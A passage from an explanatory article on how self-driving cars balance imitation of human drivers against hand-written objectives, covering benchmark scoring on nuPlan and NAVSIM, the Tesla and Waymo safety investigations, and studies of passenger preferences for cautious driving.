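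−(1 − p) + λ × [0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p)]

Without the penalty, the best p is 0.8, which matches the drivers exactly. With the penalty, it rises to 0.89 at λ = 1 and 0.98 at λ = 0.1. It never reaches 1, because log(1 − p) would then be minus infinity, so this policy will sometimes go as long as some recorded drivers do.

λ is itself a hand-set weight, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the balance by rule of thumb. But it is a single weight, between human likeness and safety.

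In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) used imitation to learn several complete driving styles, such as timid and aggressive driving. A reinforcement learner then chose among them every few moments. Its reward subtracted a little for each step of delay and a very large amount for a collision. The reward didn't need a comfort term because the people demonstrating each style already drove smoothly.

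They explain that it would be hard to write a reward that matches an aggressive human driver, and unnatural for a person to demonstrate switching between styles. They therefore use imitation to teach the styles and a written reward to teach the switching. Switching matters most when a small change in the situation calls for a completely different action, such as when a slightly faster oncoming car makes a safe left turn dangerous.

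### A rule-based planner ahead of the learned ones

Other experiments have challenged imitation more directly. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version, surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. In the reactive version, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the old car-following formula that DriveIRL was also tested against.

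| Planner | Method | Driving score, reactive | Driving score, non-reactive | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Replay of the human drive | Recording | 80 | 94 | 100 |

The last column shows how closely each planner predicted the human's path. PDM-Open, which receives no information about other traffic, predicted it best but drove badly.

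PDM-Closed was Dauner and colleagues' own planner, and it works in four steps:

1. Find the center of the lane along the route.
2. Generate 15 possible paths, combining five target speeds with three positions (on the center, or a meter to either side).
3. Simulate each path for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant speed, and score it for traffic rules, progress and comfort.
4. Follow the best path, or brake hard if even that one leads to a collision within two seconds.

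Dauner and colleagues write that their scoring function "closely resembles" nuPlan's. PDM-Closed therefore searches for paths that should score well on the test, while the imitators learned only to copy human driving. This advantage doesn't explain the whole result, because the Intelligent Driver Model doesn't score paths at all and still drove better than every imitator in the study.

PDM-Closed never changes lanes, partly because a car between two lanes often collides in nuPlan and takes a heavy penalty. It can move at most a meter from the center of its lane, so it would wait behind the delivery van until the van left. Dauner and colleagues also gave it perfect information about the map and every nearby road user.

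Learned planners have improved since. In scores that Wang collected in 2026, Diffusion Planner, which learns from human recordings, beat PDM-Closed 76 to 65 on a harder set of non-reactive tests but still lost 69 to 75 on the reactive version.

### Policies trained without human demonstrations

Reinforcement learning has produced even higher scores on nuPlan. GIGAFLOW (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) learned by *self-play*, in which copies of a policy learn by driving many cars among one another in a simulator. CaRL (Jaeger and colleagues, 2025) used large-scale simulation with a deliberately simple reward. Neither learned from human demonstrations.

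On nuPlan's main set of reactive tests, Wang and *TerraZero* (2026) both report a score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW. For CaRL, Wang reports 93.1 and *TerraZero* reports 90.6. Only the higher score puts CaRL ahead of PDM-Closed, a planner made of simple rules that scores 92.1 on the same tests.

DriveZero, from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, uses a written reward to train a teacher, then trains a student to imitate it. The teacher, DriveRL, learned by trial and error in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, with exact information about the road and traffic. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The student, also called DriveZero, sees only camera images and learns to copy the teacher's paths.

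The teacher averaged 93.57 across three sets of nuPlan tests, each in both versions. To reach that score, it compared up to 64 possible actions at each moment, simulating what would follow each one for a second. Without this search it averaged 93.01. Replays of the human drives averaged 83.1, but most of that gap comes from the reactive tests:

| Tests | DriveRL with search | Replay of the human drives |
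|---|---|---|
| Non-reactive, average of three sets | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| Reactive, average of three sets | 92.9 | 75.0 |

In a reactive test, the replayed car repeats what its driver did in the original traffic, even though the cars around it now behave differently. The non-reactive tests are a fairer comparison, and DriveRL leads by three points in them. Even these aren't a perfect record of human driving, because nuPlan's steering controller sometimes drifts from the path it is supposed to replay.

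DriveRL took its scenes and goals from recordings of human drivers. Each goal was a point the recorded car later reached. The policy learned to reach these points without data on how the drivers got there.

Its reward also overlaps heavily with the test:

| Aim | nuPlan's driving score | DriveRL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | Usually 0 for an at-fault collision | −1, and the drive ends |
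| Staying on the road | Large penalty | −2 or more depending on speed, and the drive ends |
| Keeping to the correct lane or direction | Large penalty for driving the wrong way | Part of a combined quality score |
| Time to a possible collision | Part of a weighted average | Part of the quality score |
| Speed limit | Part of the average | Part of the quality score |
| Comfort | Part of the average | Part of the quality score |
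| Progress | Part of the average, with a penalty for making none | +0.5 for reaching the goal |
| Courtesy | None | None |

DriveRL's quality score multiplies six ratings between 0 and 1, so a good rating for comfort can't make up for a bad one for safety. Over a full drive of 110 steps, the score can total at most 1 point.

Knox and colleagues' method of finding the indifference point works on this reward as well. A perfect drive earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. A car parked safely in its lane could earn 1, since none of the six ratings measures progress. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The reward therefore ranks the crash below staying parked, unlike most of the formulas in the audit, but the indifference point is only

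p = (1 + 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75

or three successful 22-second drives for every crash. (Wang's discount on later rewards raises p to about 0.83.) DriveRL drives far more safely than that, at least in simulation. Its results show that a reward can fail the audit's risk test and still produce a capable driver when the optimizer is good enough.

Whether self-play counts as progress depends on the test. Wang found that it brought DriveRL little benefit on nuPlan, and attributes this to the simulated traffic there, which doesn't reward more natural interaction. The team still used self-play to train DriveRL for real roads. In self-play, copies of one policy can settle on their own rules for who goes first, which a human driver wouldn't know. Wang cites evidence from SPICED, a 2026 system by Cornelisse and colleagues, that a small amount of human driving data can steer self-play toward conventions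 that people share.

### A benchmark score taken apart

A benchmark score is itself a hand-written objective. The original version of NAVSIM, the test that simulates a planned path for a few seconds, scores each scene with a formula that *ReactDrive* (2026) sets out:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault.
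- DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable surface.
- TTC measures whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision.
- EP measures its progress along the route.
- C measures whether acceleration, jerk and turning stay within comfort limits.

Because the score is multiplied by NC and DAC, a serious failure on either one can reduce it to 0. Among the other terms, a gain on one can offset a loss on another, in proportions that the designers chose. For example, breaking the comfort limits lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the progress.

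Wang reports these results, with each number out of 100:

| Driver | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 99.9 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| DriveZero, with extra simulated data | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 99.9 | 95.3 |

(NAVSIM calculates the total for each scene before averaging, as *PlanWAM* (2026) points out, so the columns don't combine exactly.)

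DriveZero outscored the human drivers by doing better on progress, where they lost almost all their points. It did worse than they did on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Driving on Registers* that NAVSIM measures progress against a version of the PDM planner with complete information about the scene. The humans therefore lost points for covering less ground than this planner, even though it causes more collisions than they do.

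Wang shows scenes in which the human driver hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, while DriveZero moves off smoothly. Some of those drivers were probably inattentive, but others may have been letting somebody out of a side street. NAVSIM would score that as lost progress because it has no term for courtesy.

The formula also determines what the car should do behind the delivery van. Suppose pulling out gently would break the limit on time to collision, and pulling out briskly would break the comfort limit. Waiting would break neither, but the car would make no progress during the scene.

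| Choice | TTC | EP | C | NAVSIM's weights (5, 5, 2) | More cautious weights (6, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out gently | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Pull out briskly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

With NAVSIM's weights, the brisk start scores highest, and waiting scores no better than the near miss. With the more cautious weights, waiting scores highest in the same situation.

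Under NAVSIM's formula, a car that never moves could score 0.58 in every scene. A policy that drives perfectly in 58% of scenes and crashes in the rest would have the same average, so the formula would also do poorly on the audit's test of risk.

The second version of NAVSIM multiplies the rest of the score by two more terms, one for traffic lights and one for driving in the permitted direction. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), any violation of these conditions reduces the score to zero. The weighted average also gains terms for lane keeping and another measure of comfort, each counting 2 out of 16 in the formula in *SparseDriveV2* (2026).

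Applied strictly, these rules could give a car zero for crossing the line to get around the van. NAVSIM therefore gives the car full marks on any term where the recorded human also scored 0, as *PlanWAM* describes. The car may cross the line if the recorded driver did, but not if that driver happened to wait. The benchmark's designers couldn't state in advance when breaking a rule is reasonable, so they used a demonstration to decide.

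### Comparisons that keep more things equal

One of Wang's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the demonstrations. Wang trained the same camera-based network on paths from different sources and scored the results on NAVSIM. The network scored 93.9 with human paths and 93.6 with paths from DriveRL, the reward-trained teacher. DriveRL's paths produced a higher score than human paths, 94.4, only when Wang also included the paths DriveRL would take to different destinations. Human recordings lack these alternatives because each driver took only one route. The teacher's main advantage here was thus that it could supply more demonstrations, rather than better ones.

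All these networks also learned to predict NAVSIM's component scores for their own proposed paths, then followed the path with the highest predicted total. Even the network that copied human paths therefore partly optimized a written objective.

HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic camera images, is a harder test of whether the driving carries over, because neither DriveZero nor its closest rival, DrivoR, trained on it. DriveZero completed an average of 54.5% of each route, compared with 46.4% for DrivoR, which learned its paths largely from human drivers. Both had extra simulated training data. HUGSIM's overall score uses terms similar to NAVSIM's, but the share of a route completed doesn't depend on how those terms are weighted. DriveZero's lead on this measure is therefore better evidence for its method than half a point on NAVSIM, though neither system is close to finishing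 most routes reliably.

### Leaving the weights adjustable

DrivoR, which Kirby and colleagues developed at Valeo's AI laboratory, keeps the written objective separate from the policy that proposes paths. One part of its network generates 64 paths. Training corrects only the path closest to the human's, so the others can represent different reasonable ways to drive. A second part predicts six scores for each path, for qualities such as safety, comfort and progress. The car follows the path with the best weighted combination of scores.

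The weights can change without retraining. With the figures from the van table, the car would wait if the passenger chose the cautious setting and pull out briskly if the passenger kept NAVSIM's weights. Kirby and colleagues tested a safety-oriented setting, which improved safety and comfort and reduced progress, as intended.

Much of DrivoR's performance came from choosing among paths. It scored 90.0 on NAVSIM's validation scenes when it could choose among 64 paths, but 80.1 when it produced a single path by imitating the human driver. It also did better when it predicted the six scores separately. When it predicted only one total, it scored 88.2, apparently because the separate scores are easier to learn than the formula that combines them.

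In another experiment, Kirby and colleagues took a longer stretch of each human drive, compressed it into the usual time, and added this faster path as a second example to copy. The score rose from 90.0 to 90.6 on the first version of NAVSIM but fell from 39.4 to 37.8 on the second. They explain that the first version rewards progress over comfort, while the second starts some scenes with the car out of position, where caution helps.

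Passengers can't use adjustable weights to change anything that has no score, so they can't ask DrivoR to be more courteous. The limits on comfort and time to collision also remain fixed inside the scores. Somebody must still choose the default weights. Kirby and colleagues tuned the weights for the safety-oriented setting to a benchmark, using a validation set of only seven scenes, so even that setting depends on how the benchmark's formula defines caution.

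Cao and colleagues showed participants simulated drives from near-accident scenarios. The participants significantly preferred the policy that switched between imitated driving styles to the alternatives.

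## Evidence from cars on public roads

Commercial cars combine methods that researchers compare separately in simulators, and the cars' developers describe the combination only in outline. Outsiders learn how the cars drive mainly from complaints, citations, crash reports and recalls. These records come from real traffic, but they seldom show whether a failure began with imitation, a written rule, a sensor or a person.

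### What developers take from human driving

ALVINN learned to steer from human examples in the early 1990s, and in 2016 the chipmaker NVIDIA applied the same idea to a network that steered from camera images. Commercial systems now learn much more than steering. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has used a single trained network to drive the company's cars since version 12.

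Tesla's customers supply far more recordings than the company can use. Teslarati puts the supply each day at the equivalent of 500 years of driving, or about 4.4 million hours. This is roughly ten times what Waymo used for its entire scaling study.

Choosing among these recordings is therefore a large part of the teaching. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy described selecting them with hand-set triggers, small networks that detect particular scenes, and checks for moments when events differed from the model's predictions. A driver's unexpected action may be a skilled response to a rare hazard or a mistake, so somebody has to decide which kinds of recording the model should copy.

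Tesla also trained a network to generate what the car's eight cameras would show after any given action. This simulator can learn from bad driving as well as good, because it only has to predict the result of an action. Engineers use it to replay old failures with newer driving networks. In one example, the car had originally come close to a pedestrian, but the newer network began to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. Engineers can also make another car cut in while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Elluswamy presented reinforcement learning as a possible use for the simulator, but did not claim that Tesla's cars had already learned this way.

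Wayve, a London company, also uses end-to-end learning, but its system works with many kinds of sensor, while Tesla relies on cameras. According to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Wayve's software produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. Vijay Badrinarayanan, a vice president at Wayve, said that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted, whereas human drivers become more cautious. A network could learn that caution from people, but unfamiliar situations have the fewest recordings.

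Despite its headline, the article describes Wayve's architecture and does not specify how much the network learned by imitation. Nissan, a Wayve customer, plans to put the system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

NVIDIA's Alpamayo, launched in January 2026, generates a chain of reasoning before acting. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) explains that this reasoning should help in situations missing from the training data. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo as a kind of teacher model that carmakers can adapt. A carmaker could train its own network partly on Alpamayo's output, and the network in its customers' cars would then imitate a model that itself imitates human drivers. The article names the 2026 Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first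 car to use Alpamayo, with a driver still supervising.

Waymo uses end-to-end learning alongside maps and hand-coded rules. "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale," the company told Reuters. Its researchers published their combination of cloning and a written reward in 2022, but Waymo's cars may not use it. The articles on Wayve and Alpamayo do not mention reinforcement learning.

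### Rolling stops, programmed and copied

Tesla has had to deal with rolling stops twice, for different reasons. In 2022 it recalled cars because its engineers had programmed the software to roll slowly through some stop signs. In 2023 the company was training a network on human driving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said people rarely stop completely, so Tesla had to seek out examples of full stops.

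Engineers could find the programmed behavior in the code and remove it, but a network trained on typical drivers contains no such instruction. It copies what most of the recorded drivers do, so it rolls through stop signs, just as the imitator at the busy exit cuts into the line.

Suppose a million recorded approaches to stop signs include 50,000 full stops (5%) and 950,000 rolling ones. An accurate clone that samples its actions will stop completely 5% of the time. To raise the figure to 99%, a developer could keep all the full stops but only about 505 of the rolling ones, discarding more than 99.9% of them. The developer would be using traffic law, rather than the recorded drivers' behavior, to decide which examples to keep.

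Searching for full stops also requires defining them, which includes deciding whether a car that slows to 0.3 mph for an instant counts. The definition needs a maximum speed and perhaps a minimum duration, the same numbers an engineer would put in a written rule.

Selecting only full stops for training can also introduce a new shortcut. People are probably more likely to stop completely when another car is crossing, so the selected examples may come mostly from busy intersections. A network trained on them could learn to stop for traffic but still roll through when the road is empty. The developer therefore needs examples of full stops at empty intersections, which may be hard to find.

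Mobileye's executives had used rolling stops as an example of common but incorrect driving. Filtering the recordings is a reasonable solution for stop signs, because the law clearly requires a stop. It is less suitable for the delivery van, because someone would first have to decide how large a gap drivers should leave.

### The investigation of Tesla

In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

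Eighteen complaints and one media report allege that cars failed to stop fully at red lights, failed to remain stopped, or misread the signal. In six more cases, cars drove into intersections against a red light and crashed, injuring people in four of the crashes. At least some of the cars had stopped completely before setting off. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

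Another 22 reports allege that cars entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines, or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. Eleven involve cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight. Some complaints describe more than one of these violations, so the numbers overlap.

Elluswamy had used a car's move into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle as an example of good judgment. The complaints describe similar moves in places where drivers thought them wrong. Owners write in when the network does badly, so the complaints, like Tesla's selected clips, don't show how often it makes the right choice.

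It isn't clear that imitation caused the red-light incidents either. Recorded drivers rarely stop at a red light and then drive through it, so a network that copied them accurately shouldn't do so often. A network might have learned to start moving when neighboring cars do, which would be causal confusion. But a car with a hand-written planner could make the same mistake if it read the signal for another lane.

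In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could help distinguish these explanations (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then it had received 62 complaints and identified 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including whether the software perceived the signal correctly and what it planned to do. It also requested the miles that cars had traveled with FSD on and off, which are needed to calculate a rate.

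Even those timelines may be hard to interpret. Elluswamy explained that Tesla's network can report traffic lights and other objects, but that these reports are separate from its control of the car. The network might report a red light correctly while its steering and acceleration respond to something else in the image.

FSD also requires an attentive driver, who remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the cars gave drivers enough warning to intervene. A traffic violation reflects both the network's action and the driver's failure to prevent it, and public records may omit errors that drivers corrected by braking in time.

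Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA moved the deadline for key responses to February 23 because Tesla wanted to review thousands of records by hand. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until April 13 to describe relevant software changes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows another partial extension, granted on March 20.

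Other investigations of Tesla concern different problems. In 2024, NHTSA opened one into how FSD handles poor visibility, and it has upgraded the case to an engineering analysis after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. That investigation is mainly about whether the software detects when it can't see well, which has little to do with how it balances its objectives.

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about an estimated 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. The agency began evaluating the petition on October 9. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the file lists no crashes. A network could learn to speed near schools by copying people, but it could also speed because it missed a sign.

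### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA on December 10, gives a much clearer account of why its cars passed stopped school buses. The recall covered the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed the software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a Waymo waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out or its red lights flashing.

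A feature meant to make the car drive considerately had therefore overridden a legal duty to wait. Waymo fixed this by giving staying stopped for the bus priority over moving out of the way. Rulebooks state such priorities explicitly, but their designers would still have had to foresee that both rules could apply to the same bus. Waymo did not disclose whether engineers had programmed the feature or a network had learned it, so the case does not show that written code is worse than imitation.

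Waymo found the first known event, which occurred on September 22, through its own monitoring. On October 17, NHTSA opened an evaluation of an estimated 2,000 vehicles (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed the fix between November 5 and 17 and decided on a recall in December. It reported no collisions from the fault.

The counts differ because Waymo included only citations that it had linked to this fault, while the school districts counted violations they had recorded:

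| Who counted | Latest date covered | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | November 14, 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Late January 2026 | 23 |
| Atlanta schools | Late January 2026 | 9 |

The January figures come from Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The true total may be higher. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA thought other incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week.

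CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations in Austin after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, describes one from January 12 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A driverless Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

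In the method Cohen and colleagues proposed, an imitator also asks a person when it is unsure, which helps only if the person answers well. Here the car stopped correctly and asked a sensible question, so retraining the driving policy on better demonstrations would not necessarily have prevented the violation.

Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, four before the Waymo and one after. If people were driving them, a developer who recorded this traffic would have collected five demonstrations of illegal driving. A clone trained on such scenes would learn to pass stopped school buses, and it would score higher on an open-loop test for predicting that drivers do so.

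Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News he was confident that the company's cars did better around school buses than human drivers. He said people in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen there by late January, all or nearly all in about half a school year. At that pace, they would commit roughly 50 in a full school year, or 0.5% of 10,000. They would match the human rate if they made up about 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and do worse than people if their share was smaller. The published counts don't include that share.

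Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass buses illegally. A policy that passed buses illegally as often as people do would imitate them perfectly, but it would still break the law. This fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's prediction that society won't accept from machines the lapses it accepts from people.

The case was still open in November 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA began a recall query on a Friday, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports the announcement on Monday, November 9. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after the company had installed it. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles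 over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. Both accounts can be true if the incidents after the fix happened mainly during the winter.

### Assertive driving and speed near a school

*Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Waymo has also begun reprogramming its cars to drive more aggressively. It gives no figures for the effect on safety, and the recall report does not connect the school-bus fault with this change. But if a developer makes such a change across its fleet, it changes the balance between caution and progress in thousands of cars, while a human driver can do so in only one.

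A crash in January 2026 shows how much depends on a car's speed before any danger appears. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed, but Waymo itself did the calculation for this crash.

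That comparison tests how quickly the car reacted, presumably from the same starting speed, but not whether 17 mph was the right speed beside a double-parked car when children were arriving at school. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the distance it needs is proportional to the square of its starting speed minus the square of its final speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. If the car had been doing 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child's position.

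NHTSA is investigating the car's intended behavior near schools, including its adherence to speed limits. A developer could write a rule that sets a lower speed near schools or train the car on recordings of drivers who slow down there. The second approach depends on those drivers slowing enough, which they may not do because most have never had a child run out in front of them.

Waymo used written limits as interim remedies for two other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA, the company's cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo responded by tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps. NHTSA also reports that Waymo found its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, and that it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a software remedy. Limits like these keep cars away from situations they handle badly,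 even if no one knows how the cars learned to handle them.

### Why crash rates don't settle the question

NPR reports that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR adds that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer, but it gives no independent percentages.

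Waymo's cars combine learned driving with detailed maps, rules in code and remote assistants, and they operate only in approved areas. Even if independent researchers confirmed the percentages, a low crash rate wouldn't show how much each of these contributed.

Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard compares crash rates with FSD on and off for several classes of road. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies don't account for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, all of which may influence when people switch FSD on.

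These gaps could create a large apparent difference in safety where none exists. Suppose that on one class of road, FSD and manual driving each have one crash per million miles in easy conditions and four per million in hard conditions. If drivers use FSD mostly when driving is easy, 90% of its miles might be in easy conditions, compared with half of manual miles. FSD would then average 1.3 crashes per million miles and manual driving 2.5. FSD would seem to prevent almost half of crashes, even though it was no safer in either condition.

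Comparing Tesla and Waymo would be harder still, because Tesla's customers supervise their cars while Waymo's cars have nobody in the driver's seat. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy than traditional ones. But he added, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

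Companies could study the effect of demonstrations more directly with tools they already have. Tesla can replay an old incident with a newer network, so it could also replay one with two networks that differ only in which recordings they learned from. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for all of Tesla's tests and simulations related to the alleged traffic violations, which would include any such comparison Tesla has already made.

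## Studies of human drivers and passengers

A car that copied its recorded drivers perfectly might still not drive the way its passengers want. Riding in a car feels different from driving it, and people may want a machine to take fewer risks than they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* by having people ride in a simulated car that reproduced their own driving without their knowledge.

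### Drivers as passengers

The 15 participants were students, mostly aged 18 to 24. Each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same maneuvers in four styles: their own, another participant's, a deliberately aggressive one and a deliberately defensive one. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

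In pilot tests, some people recognized their own driving from quirks such as braking too early with a stiff pedal. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the order of the maneuvers, and smoothed out small sideways movements.

They scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but most believed they were choosing their own. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, while 46 to 67% failed to identify their actual style. (Random guessing among four styles would be wrong 75% of the time.)

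The preference for caution was not universal. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style on at least one task, and the other six were apparently content with their own on all of them. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. In one of these, which resembles the van problem, the car had to change lanes around a slow vehicle while another approached fast in the next lane. On a different lane-changing task, participants on average chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own. One of them, unknowingly watching a replay, said the car left more room than they would have. The main statistical test seems to have treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

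Aggressive driving in the simulator put participants in no danger, and they couldn't feel the braking because the simulator didn't move. Cautious driving also couldn't make them late for anything. The experiment can therefore show which of four driving styles people liked, but not how many seconds of real delay they would accept for a larger gap.

The finding is still a problem for imitation. Even if a developer perfectly inferred what a person wants as a driver, the same person might want something else as a passenger. Basu and colleagues suggest supplementing demonstrations with other kinds of guidance from users.

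Participants in other experiments also favored cautious driving. *MAVERIC* (2023), a paper on personalizing automated cars, describes a study by Ekman and colleagues in which a person secretly acted as the automation. Participants trusted the defensive style more. Yusof and colleagues found that people preferred defensive driving, and that aggressive drivers preferred it even more strongly.

How a car drives around pedestrians can also affect its passengers' comfort. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) compared a calm and a more dynamic driving style, each with and without a pedestrian present. When the car drove calmly, the pedestrian made no significant difference to the lowest comfort rating. Discomfort was worst when the car drove dynamically with a pedestrian present. Some participants said they trusted the calm car more after it braked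 in good time.

### Wishes reported in a survey

A larger survey found a similar but modest preference for caution. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, asked 352 people how they drove and then how they would want a self-driving car to drive. Each answer scored 0 for cautious behavior, 0.5 for moderate behavior or 1 for aggressive behavior, such as driving more than 5 mph over the limit on a highway.

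| Group | Own driving | Preferred self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Women | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Each score averages the answers to six questions, so the overall difference of 0.10 is little more than the effect of changing one answer by one level, such as from aggressive to moderate.

People who said they trusted self-driving cars showed no significant difference between the two scores, while people who distrusted them wanted a more cautious car. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that the trusting group wants a car that drives as they do, but a real difference can also fail to reach significance when a group is small. If people want larger gaps because they doubt the car's competence, some might accept smaller ones after using it for a while. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't test this.

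The study also relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, though Basu and colleagues' participants often failed to recognize their own driving style. And people can say on a questionnaire that they want a cautious car without having to accept any drawbacks of riding in one.

### Riders in driverless taxis

Driverless taxi riders have had to wait while the car was being careful. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), Deng and He interviewed 18 riders in Chinese cities in October and November 2025. The riders had each taken between one and more than 100 rides, mostly with Baidu's Apollo Go service. Deng and He also took 22 rides themselves.

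Many riders found the cars too cautious. One said that a car kept letting others go and recalled seeing it stand still for more than 30 minutes. Another said that drivers cut in front of the car because it wouldn't compete for a lane, and that nobody in a hurry should choose it. The cautious driving wasn't always smooth. A passenger in Wuhan said the car kept braking hard when local drivers changed lanes, because they don't necessarily yield. Two robotaxis that met at a turn waited for each other for 10 to 20 minutes, by one passenger's estimate.

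One rider objected to the robotaxis' strict obedience to the law. A human taxi driver would cross a solid line to turn around, but the robotaxi drove perhaps another kilometer to make a legal U-turn. He wanted the car to bend the rules slightly in some situations, within clear boundaries and only when passengers were safe. But other riders considered robotaxis safer than human drivers because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law.

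These complaints are compatible with the simulator results. A passenger can want a car to leave more room than they would when driving, but still not want it to give way to everyone. A passenger's preferences may also change from day to day. The rider who complained about the U-turn wanted a faster mode for when he was in a hurry and a smoother one for elderly or pregnant passengers.

The interviews show what can annoy or reassure people in real traffic, but not how common each reaction is. Deng and He recruited the riders, all between 19 and 29, through social media and referrals. Low fares had attracted many of them, and people too frightened to try a robotaxi could not take part.

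### How often drivers speed

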